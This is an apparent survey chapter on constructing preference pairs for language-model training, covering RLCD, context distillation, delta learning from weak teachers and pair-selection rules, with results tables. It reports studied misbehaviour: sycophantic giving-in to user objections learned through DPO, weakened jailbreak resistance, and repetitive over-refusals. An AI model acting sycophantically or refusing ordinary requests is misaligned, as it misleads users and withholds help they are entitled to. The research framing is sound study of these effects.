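$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sqrt 2$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two answers. This gives 50% when the prompts have no effect, 75% at a shift of about 0.95, and 98% at a shift of 3. So in this model opposite prompts beat the judge once they move the average answer by about one standard deviation.

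The drawback is that close pairs become rare, making up about 11% of pairs under RLAIF but only about 1% under RLCD with a shift of 3. The few that remain have better labels than the judge would give them (57.4% correct), because even nearly tied answers are more likely to be in the intended order than in the reverse.

Opposite prompts offer less of an advantage when the judge is more accurate. If the judge's errors were half as large, it would label 85% of ordinary pairs correctly, and the prompts would need a shift of about 1.5 to match that accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest weaker contrasts for larger models. They add that with an accurate enough judge, a developer could deliberately make the two answers closer than random sampling does.

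### How RLCD compared with RLAIF

The experiments covered harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlining, with about 40,000 prompts for each. LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B generated the data and, for RLAIF, also judged it. The model trained on the data was always LLaMA-7B. Human raters compared 200 pairs of outputs for each matchup on an eight-point scale, which Yang and colleagues converted so that the two methods' scores add up to 9. GPT-4 also picked the better output in each of 1,000 examples.

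| Task | Human ratings, 7B data (RLCD to RLAIF) | Human ratings, 30B data | GPT-4 prefers RLCD, 7B data | GPT-4 prefers RLCD, 30B data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 to 3.38 | 4.71 to 4.29 | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 to 3.12 | 4.51 to 4.49 | 85.4% | 47.8% |
| Story outlines | 5.97 to 3.03 | 4.76 to 4.24 | 78.5% | 35.9% |

RLCD's large lead over RLAIF with data from a 7B model almost disappears with data from a 30B model, where GPT-4 prefers RLAIF on two of the three tasks. On helpfulness, this is mostly because RLAIF improved. Yang and colleagues also scored the outputs with a separate reward model trained on human preferences. RLAIF's helpfulness score rose from 0.06 with 7B data to 0.91 with 30B data, while RLCD's fell from 0.98 to 0.80, so the larger generator doesn't seem to have helped RLCD.

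The same kind of reward model can check the labels in the training pairs:

| Correct labels | Harmlessness, 7B | Harmlessness, 30B | Helpfulness, 7B | Helpfulness, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 44% | 46% | 56% | 66% |
| RLCD | 54% | 60% | 68% | 74% |

Under the label-noise formula, RLAIF would need nine times as many helpfulness pairs as RLCD to get an equally clear signal at 7B, but only 2.25 times as many at 30B. This fits well with RLCD's smaller lead over RLAIF at 30B.

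The harmlessness results don't fit, because RLAIF's labels were worse than chance at both sizes, yet its deficit in human ratings shrank from 2.24 points to 0.42. RLAIF's harmlessness reward models also agreed with human labels less than half the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of the judge's instructions asked for helpfulness too, which can conflict with harmlessness, and that the human labels may contain errors. I therefore put much less weight on the harmlessness accuracies than on the helpfulness ones.

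Length may also explain some of the lead. On helpfulness prompts, the model trained with RLCD on 7B data wrote 118 tokens on average, against 35 for RLAIF. With 30B data, the averages were 108 and 85, so the gap in length narrowed along with the gap in ratings. Yang and colleagues point out that longer answers may be more helpful, which is plausible when the alternative is 35 tokens long. But we can't tell from the ratings whether people preferred the longer answers because they were more helpful or just because they were longer.

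### Was it the labels or the texts?

RLCD changes both the answers and the way they get their labels. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues kept the pairs from the opposite prompts but had RLAIF's judge relabel them. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the original RLCD to this variant and to ordinary RLAIF.

| GPT-4 prefers RLCD over | Harmlessness, 7B | Helpfulness, 7B | Outlines, 7B | Harmlessness, 30B | Helpfulness, 30B | Outlines, 30B |
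|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD pairs with judged labels | 86.0% | 86.3% | 88.8% | 54.6% | 47.3% | 36.4% |
| RLAIF | 84.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% | 60.3% | 47.8% | 35.9% |

The two rows are very similar. Once the judge supplied the labels, pairs from opposite prompts seem to have worked about as well as pairs from a single prompt, and slightly worse in some columns. This suggests that RLCD's advantage at 7B came from knowing which answer was meant to be better, and that the larger difference between the texts did little by itself. The comparison is indirect, since both rows measure the distance from RLCD. The result is surprising, because pairs that differ more should be easier to judge, but LLaMA-7B may have been too poor a judge to benefit. Yang and colleagues mention that small models asked which answer is "less harmful" sometimes choose the worse one, apparently because the question contains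 the word "harmful".

A second control gave RLAIF the positive prompt for both answers. GPT-4 still preferred RLCD 89.9% of the time on helpfulness and 81.2% on harmlessness, so better instructions for the chosen response can't explain RLCD's lead at 7B. This is some evidence against Pan and colleagues' view that the quality of the chosen response matters most, but it isn't a clean test because the two methods also got their labels from different sources.

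Improving the judge helped RLAIF. When Yang and colleagues added worked examples to the 30B judge's prompt, GPT-4 rated the resulting model more harmless than RLCD's in 57.9% of comparisons. However, GPT-4 also rated it less helpful in 56.9%, and many of its answers repeated the same apology followed by an offer to ask questions. LLaMA-30B is a weak judge by current standards, so developers who have a good judge for the trait they want to teach shouldn't expect anything like RLCD's 7B results.

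### How much the negative prompt adds

Comparing RLCD with context distillation is another way to measure the value of contrast, because context distillation uses the same positive answers but no negative ones. With 7B data, Yang and colleagues' raters preferred RLCD by 5.73 to 3.27 on helpfulness but only by 4.51 to 4.49 on harmlessness. The helpfulness lead was almost the same with 30B data, at 5.72 to 3.28. Neither method uses a judge, so a better judge can't close the gap between them.

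Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) later compared all three methods on Llama 2 7B and 13B in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*. An outside model scored the outputs on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety prompts, with lower scores for less harmful outputs.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.28 | 6.05 |
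| RLAIF | 6.12 | 5.13 |
| Context distillation | 3.58 | 0.04 |
| RLCD | 3.32 | −0.14 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 1.92 | −1.11 |

RLCD again beats RLAIF by a wide margin on harmlessness, but context distillation achieves more than 90% of RLCD's improvement at both sizes. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the positive prompt, with the negative prompt adding little. The pattern is different for helpfulness in Yang and colleagues' data, perhaps because a model can learn to refuse by imitation more easily than it can learn to give full answers.

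Liu and colleagues' own method starts with opposite prompts too. It then scores each pair by asking how much more likely each answer is under the positive prompt than under the negative one:

$$R = \log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid p_+,x)}{\pi(y_1\mid p_-,x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid p_+,x)}{\pi(y_2\mid p_-,x)}$$

Here $x$ is the user's question, $y_1$ is the answer to the positive prompt $p_+$, and $y_2$ is the answer to the negative prompt $p_-$. A large positive $R$ means that, according to the model's own probabilities, the first answer is much more typical of the positive prompt than the second. Liu and colleagues train with DPO but subtract a capped multiple of $R$ from the margin inside the loss, so the model has to separate the answers further when $R$ is high.

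They also tested the method with each part removed. When they sampled both answers from the same prompt, GPT-4 preferred the full method by 53% to 24%, with the rest ties. When they kept the opposite prompts but dropped the score, the full method won by only 30% to 17%. In this setting, contrast between the texts appears to matter, unlike in Yang and colleagues' relabeling test. The accuracy of the labels may explain the disagreement, since wide contrast helps little if the judge can't tell which answer is better. On pairs from opposite prompts, the sign of $R$ from the 7B model matched human labels 79.4% of the time, while the same model matched them only 56.8% of the time when asked in words which answer was better.

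### Pairs without a negative prompt

The rejected response can come from a plain prompt instead of one that asks for bad behavior. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) taught small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) eleven personas, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a deliberately misaligned one. For each persona, they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements about the assistant's character. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, was given the constitution and generated the chosen responses in character. The model in training generated the rejected responses by answering the same prompts without any special instructions.

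The rejected response is then what the model would normally write, so it can't be a caricature. To keep the constitution's wording out of the answers, Maiya and colleagues also told the teacher not to disclose its traits or comment on them, and they removed the teacher's instructions and reasoning from the training data.

The drawback is that the two answers come from different models. GLM writes the chosen answer in every pair, so the student can learn GLM's habits along with the persona. The published tests can't easily separate the two. One uses a classifier to identify which of the eleven personas wrote an answer, but all eleven had the same teacher, so the classifier can't use the habits they share to distinguish them. Another ranks about 150 traits by how readily a model adopts them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training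 on the loving constitution. Maiya and colleagues interpret this as convergence on the same persona, but learning from the same teacher could also have made the rankings more similar.

When users told the models to stop role-playing, the trained models stayed in character better on average than models given the persona through a system prompt or activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations in a chosen direction. Part of this came from a second training stage, which fine-tuned each model on 12,000 transcripts in which it described itself or talked to a copy of itself. In one test, the untrained model wrote the first reply and the trained model continued. The classifier's F1 score for recognizing the persona, where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma after DPO alone, and rose to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 after the second stage. None of these comparisons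 included models trained on judged pairs, so they don't show whether such pairs would have worked as well.

Researchers use a related method to train diffusion models, which generate images by removing random noise in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. Earlier work paired good images with intentionally degraded ones. Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, apply the contrast to each step instead of the finished image. In the version that needs no labeled data, a frozen model predicts the noise once with the original prompt and once with a corrupted version of it. The model being trained then learns, through a loss modeled on DPO, to stay close to the first prediction and move away from the second. They report that their approach consistently improved the starting models and was competitive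 with methods that use human labels.

Taken literally, this is almost the reverse of context distillation. The preferred target is what the frozen model already predicts, so that half of the loss has no gradient at the first step. At that step, the model learns only by moving away from the prediction made with the corrupted prompt.

### How opposite prompts go wrong

The reputation example is unusually clean. Yang and colleagues also print several randomly selected pairs, which contain all the failures a developer should look for.

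Sometimes the model does not follow the negative prompt. In one example, a user insists that fat people are lazy and smell. Given the negative prompt, LLaMA-30B wrote that fatness "gets stigmatized" and offered to talk more about it. Its answer to the positive prompt was only a question about whether the user had ever met a fat person. RLCD labels the kinder answer as rejected, and since nobody checks the pairs, the reward model is trained on the wrong label. Models that have already had safety training may fail to follow the negative prompt more often. Liu and colleagues note that the rejected response only has to be worse than the chosen one, not dangerous, so a milder negative prompt may be enough for such models.

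The wording of the prompt can also leak into the answer. When another user asks how to vandalize a mailbox, LLaMA-30B's answer to the negative prompt refers to the user's "unethical, immoral, illegal desires". One of the sixteen negative descriptions was "(illegal, unethical, immoral response)". A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to penalize those words, even though a sensible refusal might well use them. Positive prompts can leak too. One of LLaMA-7B's chosen responses includes a note in parentheses about what "the assistant should also do", much like the descriptions in the prompts.

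Caricature is harder to avoid, because asking for the opposite of a trait invites an extreme answer. With the 30B model, the negative answer to the user who wants to make the accusation promises a strategy "that will guarantee the claim will stick" and offers to spread the claim through the news media. The positive answer is also overdone. It tells the user to "stop being a horrible human being", which a developer who wants a harmless assistant probably doesn't want either. The negative answer teaches the model to avoid something it would rarely write unprompted, and the two answers are so easy to tell apart that the pair will soon have little weight in DPO.

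The trained models can also overdo the trait. When Yang and colleagues used descriptions that asked for harmlessness but not helpfulness, the model often gave replies unrelated to the conversation. Even with the original descriptions, the model trained on 7B data gave repetitive refusals. In a sample of its outputs on the harmlessness prompts, 66% of three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 97% for RLAIF.

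Liu and colleagues' score, $R$, can identify some of the mislabeled pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 preferred the answer to the positive prompt in only 35% of pairs with an $R$ between 0 and 10, but in 80% of those with an $R$ above 30. A developer could discard the low-scoring pairs, or at least read a sample of them. But the score works only on text the model wrote itself. On the answers that came with the dataset, the 7B model's score matched human labels 51.0% of the time. It would probably be a poor check on pairs like Maiya and colleagues', whose chosen responses come from another model.

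## Pairing a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's

A developer can also give the same prompt to two models of different ability and mark the stronger model's answer as chosen. Like prompting one model in two ways, this needs no judge. Geng and colleagues argue that the chosen answers don't have to come from a very good model. According to their delta learning hypothesis, a clear difference between two weak answers can improve a model that already writes better answers than both.

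They state the hypothesis in terms of utility, a number for whatever the developer wants more of. The hypothesis is that some natural preference pairs can train a model to exceed the level of the chosen response, even when that response has no more utility than the model's own answers. SFT on such a response does harm or at best has no effect. Since the hypothesis claims only that such pairs exist, a set of pairs that teaches a model nothing doesn't refute it.

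The idea came from a pilot study using UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. Geng and colleagues removed every answer from models roughly as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

### Counting bold headings

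For a cleaner test, they defined utility as the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training. They trained it on answers with fixed numbers of headings, then counted the headings in its answers to new prompts.

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
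| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on three-heading answers lowered the model's heading count toward three. DPO with the same answers as chosen responses and two-heading answers as rejected ones raised it to 81.1. The two controls show that this increase depended on the data. When both answers had the same number of headings, the count barely changed, and when the pairs were reversed, it fell to 1.1, lower than in either answer.

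The result supports the hypothesis, but the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading, even though the preferred answers had only three headings and the rejected ones two. Any general push toward headings lowers the DPO loss on these pairs, and nothing in the loss limits the number to three. In the same way, a developer who pairs slightly warm answers with neutral ones could get a gushing assistant, so it is worth measuring the target attribute during training and not only at the end.

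### A model's own answers against its smaller sibling's

Answer quality is harder to control than the number of headings. To ensure that no chosen response was better than the student model could already produce, Geng and colleagues had the student, Llama 3.1 8B, write the chosen responses itself. It answered 50,000 prompts, always taking the most likely next token, and Llama 3.2 3B wrote the rejected responses the same way.

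| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

A gain of 0.4 points is small, and the score on one of the eight benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard, fell by 1.3. The 1.1-point difference between the two DPO runs is better evidence, because both runs used the same texts and only the labels differed.

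### Labeling by model size

The large-scale test started from Tülu 3, an open recipe for turning Llama 3.1 base models into assistants. For its preference data, the Tülu team collected answers to about 271,000 prompts from a pool of models, some with more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the answers, at a cost of about $10,000, and the highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen response.

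Geng and colleagues kept the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and the prompts, except for some duplicates. They dropped the large models and the judge. In their best version, they labeled responses by model size alone, so every chosen response came from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
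| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | a pool of mostly stronger models | 63.0 |

The averages cover eleven benchmarks. More than a third of the best version's gain comes from one of them, AlpacaEval 2, which uses a model to judge the answers and corrects the score for length. The conclusion holds without it, since the small-model pairs and the original pairs then tie at 66.1, even though GPT-4o rated the original chosen responses higher on average (4.44 out of 5) than the Qwen 3B ones (3.98).

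But the best version isn't a strict test of the hypothesis, because its chosen model, Qwen 3B, isn't weaker than the student. The two have nearly the same average score, and Qwen 3B scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, compared with the student's 31.2. The 1.5B-over-0.5B pairs are a better test. Their chosen model averages 11.4 points less than the student, yet the student gained 2.1 points. About two fifths of that gain is again on MATH, where even the 1.5B model beats the student. But the student also improved on benchmarks where the chosen model is much worse. On grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K), where the chosen model scores 66.2, the student went from 76.0 to 79.8. On BIG-Bench Hard, where the chosen model scores 45.9, the student went from 69.2 to 70.8.

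Always labeling the larger model's answer as better is crude, because the smaller model sometimes writes the better one. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, its labels matched the size labels 80.5% of the time. If GPT-4o were always right, 19.5% of the size labels would be wrong, and by the label-noise formula, training would need 2.7 times as many pairs as it would with perfect labels. Yet training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from size labels. Geng and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's bias toward long answers lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2, where the model trained on its labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer. The result may also be partly because 265,000 pairs were plenty for either set of labels, or because the two sets differed mostly on pairs where the answers were about equally good.

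The recipe also worked on a second student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which improved from 50.0 to 55.0 when trained on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs. Training it on its own original preference data gave 54.8.

### How far a wider quality gap helped

Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5B to 72B, which gives 21 possible pairs of models. Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each pair, always using the larger model's answers as the chosen ones, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT separately on each dataset. They measured the quality gap by having GPT-4o score 10,000 answers from each model on a five-point scale.

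Gains grew with the average quality gap up to about 0.55 points and then leveled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve, although its developers built it in a completely different way. The one dataset with Qwen 1.5B as the chosen model brought a smaller gain than expected from its gap, perhaps because Qwen 1.5B was the only chosen model much weaker than the student. Once the chosen model was about as good as the student, using a stronger one added little. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, find that the quality of the chosen response matters most.

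The sweep doesn't isolate the effect of the quality gap, because a wide gap requires a small model on the rejected side, and small models have particular failings, such as repeating themselves until they hit the length limit. The curve could therefore partly reflect the student learning to avoid those failings, rather than the size of the gap.

Two datasets made the student worse: the one that paired the 72B model's answers with the 32B model's, and the one that paired them with the 14B model's. In both runs, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell, a form of likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues tentatively suggest that this does more harm when both answers are much better than the student's own, because training then makes good behavior less likely. They leave open what a pair needs besides a wide gap between its answers.

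### Why two flawed teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a language model. Each model is an arrow in a high-dimensional space, and it labels an input 1 if the angle between the input and the arrow is less than 90 degrees, and 0 otherwise. One ideal arrow gives every input its true label. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the ideal one, so the cosine of that angle, $\alpha$, measures its ability. $\alpha$ is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than guessing.

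Two teachers label random inputs. Training raises the probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's, so the two effects cancel when the teachers agree. On average, training moves the student in the direction of the better teacher's vector minus the worse teacher's. This difference plays the same role as the difference vector in DPO.

Each arrow has a part that lies along the ideal arrow and an error part at right angles to it. When we subtract one teacher from the other, the part along the ideal has length $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$. This is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, no matter how poor both are. The error parts are left over from the same subtraction and may push the student off course. Early training improves the student exactly when

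$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;-\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\rangle\;>\;0$$

where $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ belong to the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher, all the arrows have length 1, and $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are their error parts.

The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The second term measures how much the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own. Errors that both teachers make to the same degree cancel out, which is a reason to choose both teachers from the same model family. Errors that the student shares only with the rejected teacher help, because training pushes the student away from them. The harmful errors are those the student shares with the chosen teacher but not with the rejected one.

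In a space with many dimensions, random arrows are almost always close to perpendicular, so the second term is usually small. For example, if a student is right 80% of the time and its two teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs would improve the student when there are more than 2,000 dimensions. But real language models learn from overlapping data and are likely to share mistakes. In the same example, the useful signal is only 0.096. If the rejected teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's, training starts to do harm once the cosine between the chosen teacher's errors and the student's exceeds 0.25.

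The theorem also guarantees very little improvement. If all three models' errors are unrelated, the student in the example peaks at about 80.2% accuracy. Continuing along the same line then lowers its accuracy, which eventually approaches 57%, below that of both teachers. The simplified loss behind the theorem lacks DPO's shrinking weight, so a language model needn't decline this way, but the heading test shows that DPO can overshoot too.

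### Use in released models

Within months of each other, two open model families used preference pairs in which a larger model's answer was chosen over a smaller model's. One was SmolLM3, a 3B model that can either answer directly or write out its reasoning first. For the reasoning mode, Hugging Face took chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B (*SmolLM3*, 2025). For direct answers, it used the existing Tülu 3 pairs. Training with anchored preference optimization, a variant of DPO (D'Oosterlinck and colleagues), brought gains in mathematics, science, coding, chat and other areas. Hugging Face didn't compare these pairs with any others, so the gains can't be attributed to the pairing method.

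*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the Allen Institute for AI's model family of the same name, states that high contrast between the two answers was critical for improving models with DPO. The Olmo team deliberately lowered the quality of the rejected responses in their judged pairs, and the new pairs clearly outperformed the preference data from OLMo 2. According to *from research to practice*, a set of lecture slides that accompanies Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, the team put weak models into the judge's pool, used the worst answer as the rejected one, and added pairs labeled by model size.

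*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the final mix for the 7B model. It contains 125,000 pairs labeled by model size, again with Qwen3-32B's answer preferred over Qwen3-0.6B's; 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1, with answers from a pool of 23 models; and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The Olmo developers combined the two main kinds of pairs because each improved different benchmarks.

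Neither release tests the surprising part of the hypothesis, that a student can improve even when the chosen responses are no better than its own. Qwen3-32B is far stronger than a 3B or 7B student, so the chosen responses were better than the student's own in both cases. The developers adopted the cheap labeling method and the wide gap between paired answers, but they did not use weak teachers.

### Traits that come with size

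Larger models usually give better answers overall, but they aren't better on every trait. Geng and colleagues found an exception in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.6 over three tests, while the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B did better, at 71.1. Training Tülu on pairs that prefer the 3B model's answers lowered its score from 90.1 to 74.7. They suggest that the pairs taught Tülu to favor the worse behavior on this trait.

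This can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model, yet Tülu's score still fell to 82.0 with the Llama pairs. It fell to 79.1 with the original Tülu 3 data. Geng and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the prompts, which all these datasets share.

Blank and colleagues found a clearer case in Olmo 3. They studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model answers a factual question correctly and then gives in when the user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer and followed up with eleven objections, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

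To find the cause, they retrained the SFT model on each kind of pair separately. The judged pairs produced less than half the increase. The size-labeled pairs raised the rate to 35%, and reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6%. Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so the student seems to have learned the difference between its two teachers.

A developer reading the pairs would have found almost no sign of the problem. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, only 11 involve a user correcting a fact, and none shows a model giving in wrongly. Removing as many as 60,000 examples with a method that traces behaviors to training data had little effect, so the signal appears to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

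Blank and colleagues then trained the student on answers from 15 pairs of teachers in the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. The log ratio of the two teachers' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Larger models in these families also tend to be more sycophantic, so some of that correlation may reflect size. Still, SFT on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, so the rejected responses must have contributed.

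This is some of the best evidence that a student learns from the difference between its teachers, and it makes always preferring the larger model's answer look riskier. A developer can measure both teachers on the traits that matter before generating any pairs. If the larger model is worse on one of those traits, the student will probably learn that weakness too.

### Attempts to extend the result in 2026

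Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tried the idea on models that reason at length. They trained Nemotron-8B on pairs that preferred an s1-7B answer to an s1-3B answer, without checking whether either was correct. For comparison, they built pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, using a verifier to put a correct answer over an incorrect one. SFT on the s1-7B answers made Nemotron-8B worse at mathematics and SFT on the DeepSeek-R1 answers made it better, but DPO on either set of pairs improved it by a similar amount.

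They then kept s1-3B as the rejected model and replaced s1-7B with stronger models, up to Nemotron-49B. Results hardly changed in mathematics, the subject of the training problems, but kept improving in other sciences and coding. The student was already good at mathematics, which may explain the difference. As in Geng and colleagues' sweep, the design can't separate two effects, since a stronger chosen model both improves the chosen responses and widens the quality gap.

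Another experiment by Lee and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. They took both answers from a single model, Nemotron-4B, and trained the student on every combination of correct and incorrect answers as chosen and rejected. All four combinations raised its mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the chosen answer was incorrect. Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning provides much of the training signal, whether or not the final answer is correct. A gain of a point or so could also come from preference training in general, so a small gain with weak pairs is not convincing without a reversed control like the ones Geng and colleagues ran.

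Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, tested whether combining several pairs of weak teachers improves a student more than using one pair. All the teachers scored below the main student, Qwen3-8B. For each pair, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original model unchanged, then merged the adapters. The best single pair raised the student's average on reasoning benchmarks by 4.7 points, and three merged adapters raised it by 6.8. Training on all the pairs together did worse than the best single pair, and training on one dataset after another lowered the student's average below its starting score.

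They extended the test to search tasks, which require looking things up in several steps. DPO cut the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97% to 83% in early trials, so they switched to a loss that also trains the model to imitate the chosen response. Training with the best single pair then raised the score by 3.0 points, and merging four adapters raised it by 7.3. SFT on Qwen3-4B's chosen responses alone made the student worse, so imitation doesn't explain the gains.

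The most serious challenge comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts and replaced the answers with those of one larger and one smaller model. The table shows the change in each student's average over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

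| Student | Original judged pairs | Qwen3-4B over 0.6B | Average of five model pairs | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +1.64 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | −1.02 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | −0.71 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | +1.14 | −2.99 | – | – |
| Aya 23 8B | +1.77 | +0.76 | – | – |

Every student did better with the judged pairs, and so did OLMo-2-1B-SFT, the model the prompts were meant for. It gained 4.80 points on four benchmarks from the original judged pairs and lost 0.14 on average from the data written by the five model pairs. Curci and colleagues blame the constant difference in style that results when the same two models write every pair.

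For the last column, they sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark results and drew the two answers in each pair from different tiers. This requires no judge, and it makes the chosen response harder to recognize by its style. Three of the four students gained more than with a single pair of models, though all four gained less than with the judged data.

These results conflict with Geng and colleagues' finding on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, where small-model pairs worked as well as the judged data. The students differ in size, and Curci and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides by answer length. They also trained on fewer examples, 1,000 batches of 128. Perhaps most importantly, they used none of Geng and colleagues' model pairs among their five, so the choice of teachers may matter more than how far apart the teachers are in strength. A developer with only two models should therefore try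 the pairs on a small scale first, with a low learning rate. In Curci and colleagues' runs on single-pair data, a rate of $10^{-6}$ often caused large losses, and the best results frequently came at $10^{-7}$.

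## Choosing how wide the quality gap should be

When two models write the answers, a developer sets the quality gap by choosing the models. Many developers instead collect several answers to each prompt, score them with a reward model or a judge, and pick one pair. Sixteen answers give 120 possible pairs. The choice of pair determines both the quality of the chosen response and the gap between it and the rejected one, so their effects are hard to separate.

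Four rules are in common use:

- Best against worst takes the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response.
- Best against random keeps the highest-scoring answer but draws the rejected response at random from the rest.
- A minimum gap keeps every pair whose scores differ by more than a threshold.
- A fixed position takes the rejected response from a set point in the distribution of scores, such as two standard deviations (SD) below the mean for that prompt.

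The effect of pairing the best answer with the worst depends on how many answers are sampled. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best answer is on average 1.2 SD above the mean in a pool of 5, 1.8 SD above in a pool of 16, and 2.7 SD above in a pool of 200. The average gap between best and worst grows from 2.3 SD to 3.5 and then 5.5. A developer who samples more answers to find a better chosen response therefore also gets a worse rejected one.

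Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of three of these rules in *RS-DPO*. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and scored them with a reward model. Their own method kept every pair for which $\sigma((r_1-r_2)/\tau)$ exceeded a threshold $\eta$, which means a reward gap of more than $\tau\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. This rule gave the best results, followed by pairing the best answer with the worst. Pairing the best answer with a random one left the model below its SFT starting point on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. Khaki and colleagues suggest that a random draw sometimes picks another good answer, which makes the training noisy.

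The minimum-gap rule had an advantage unrelated to the gap, because it could keep many pairs per prompt while the other two rules kept one. Pan and colleagues later cite the study as showing that pairing the best answer with the worst gives similar results to pairing it with a random one, but the study reports that pairing best with worst consistently did better.

### Why not take the lowest-scoring answer?

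In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how well pairing the best answer with the worst works as more answers are sampled per prompt. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and fine-tuned the base versions first. Each model answered prompts from UltraFeedback, and the reward model ArmoRM scored the answers. Going from 5 samples per prompt to 200 did not steadily improve any of the models, and some got worse.

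They then sampled 200 answers per prompt and marked seven positions in the scores: the lowest, the highest, the mean, and one and two SD above and below the mean. Taking the chosen response from a higher position than the rejected one gives 21 combinations. They trained each of the four starting models separately on each combination, which produced 84 models, and measured their length-controlled (LC) win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

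The table shows the runs that used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response. Only the rejected response changes from row to row.

| Rejected response | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| Mean − 2 SD | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| Mean − 1 SD | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
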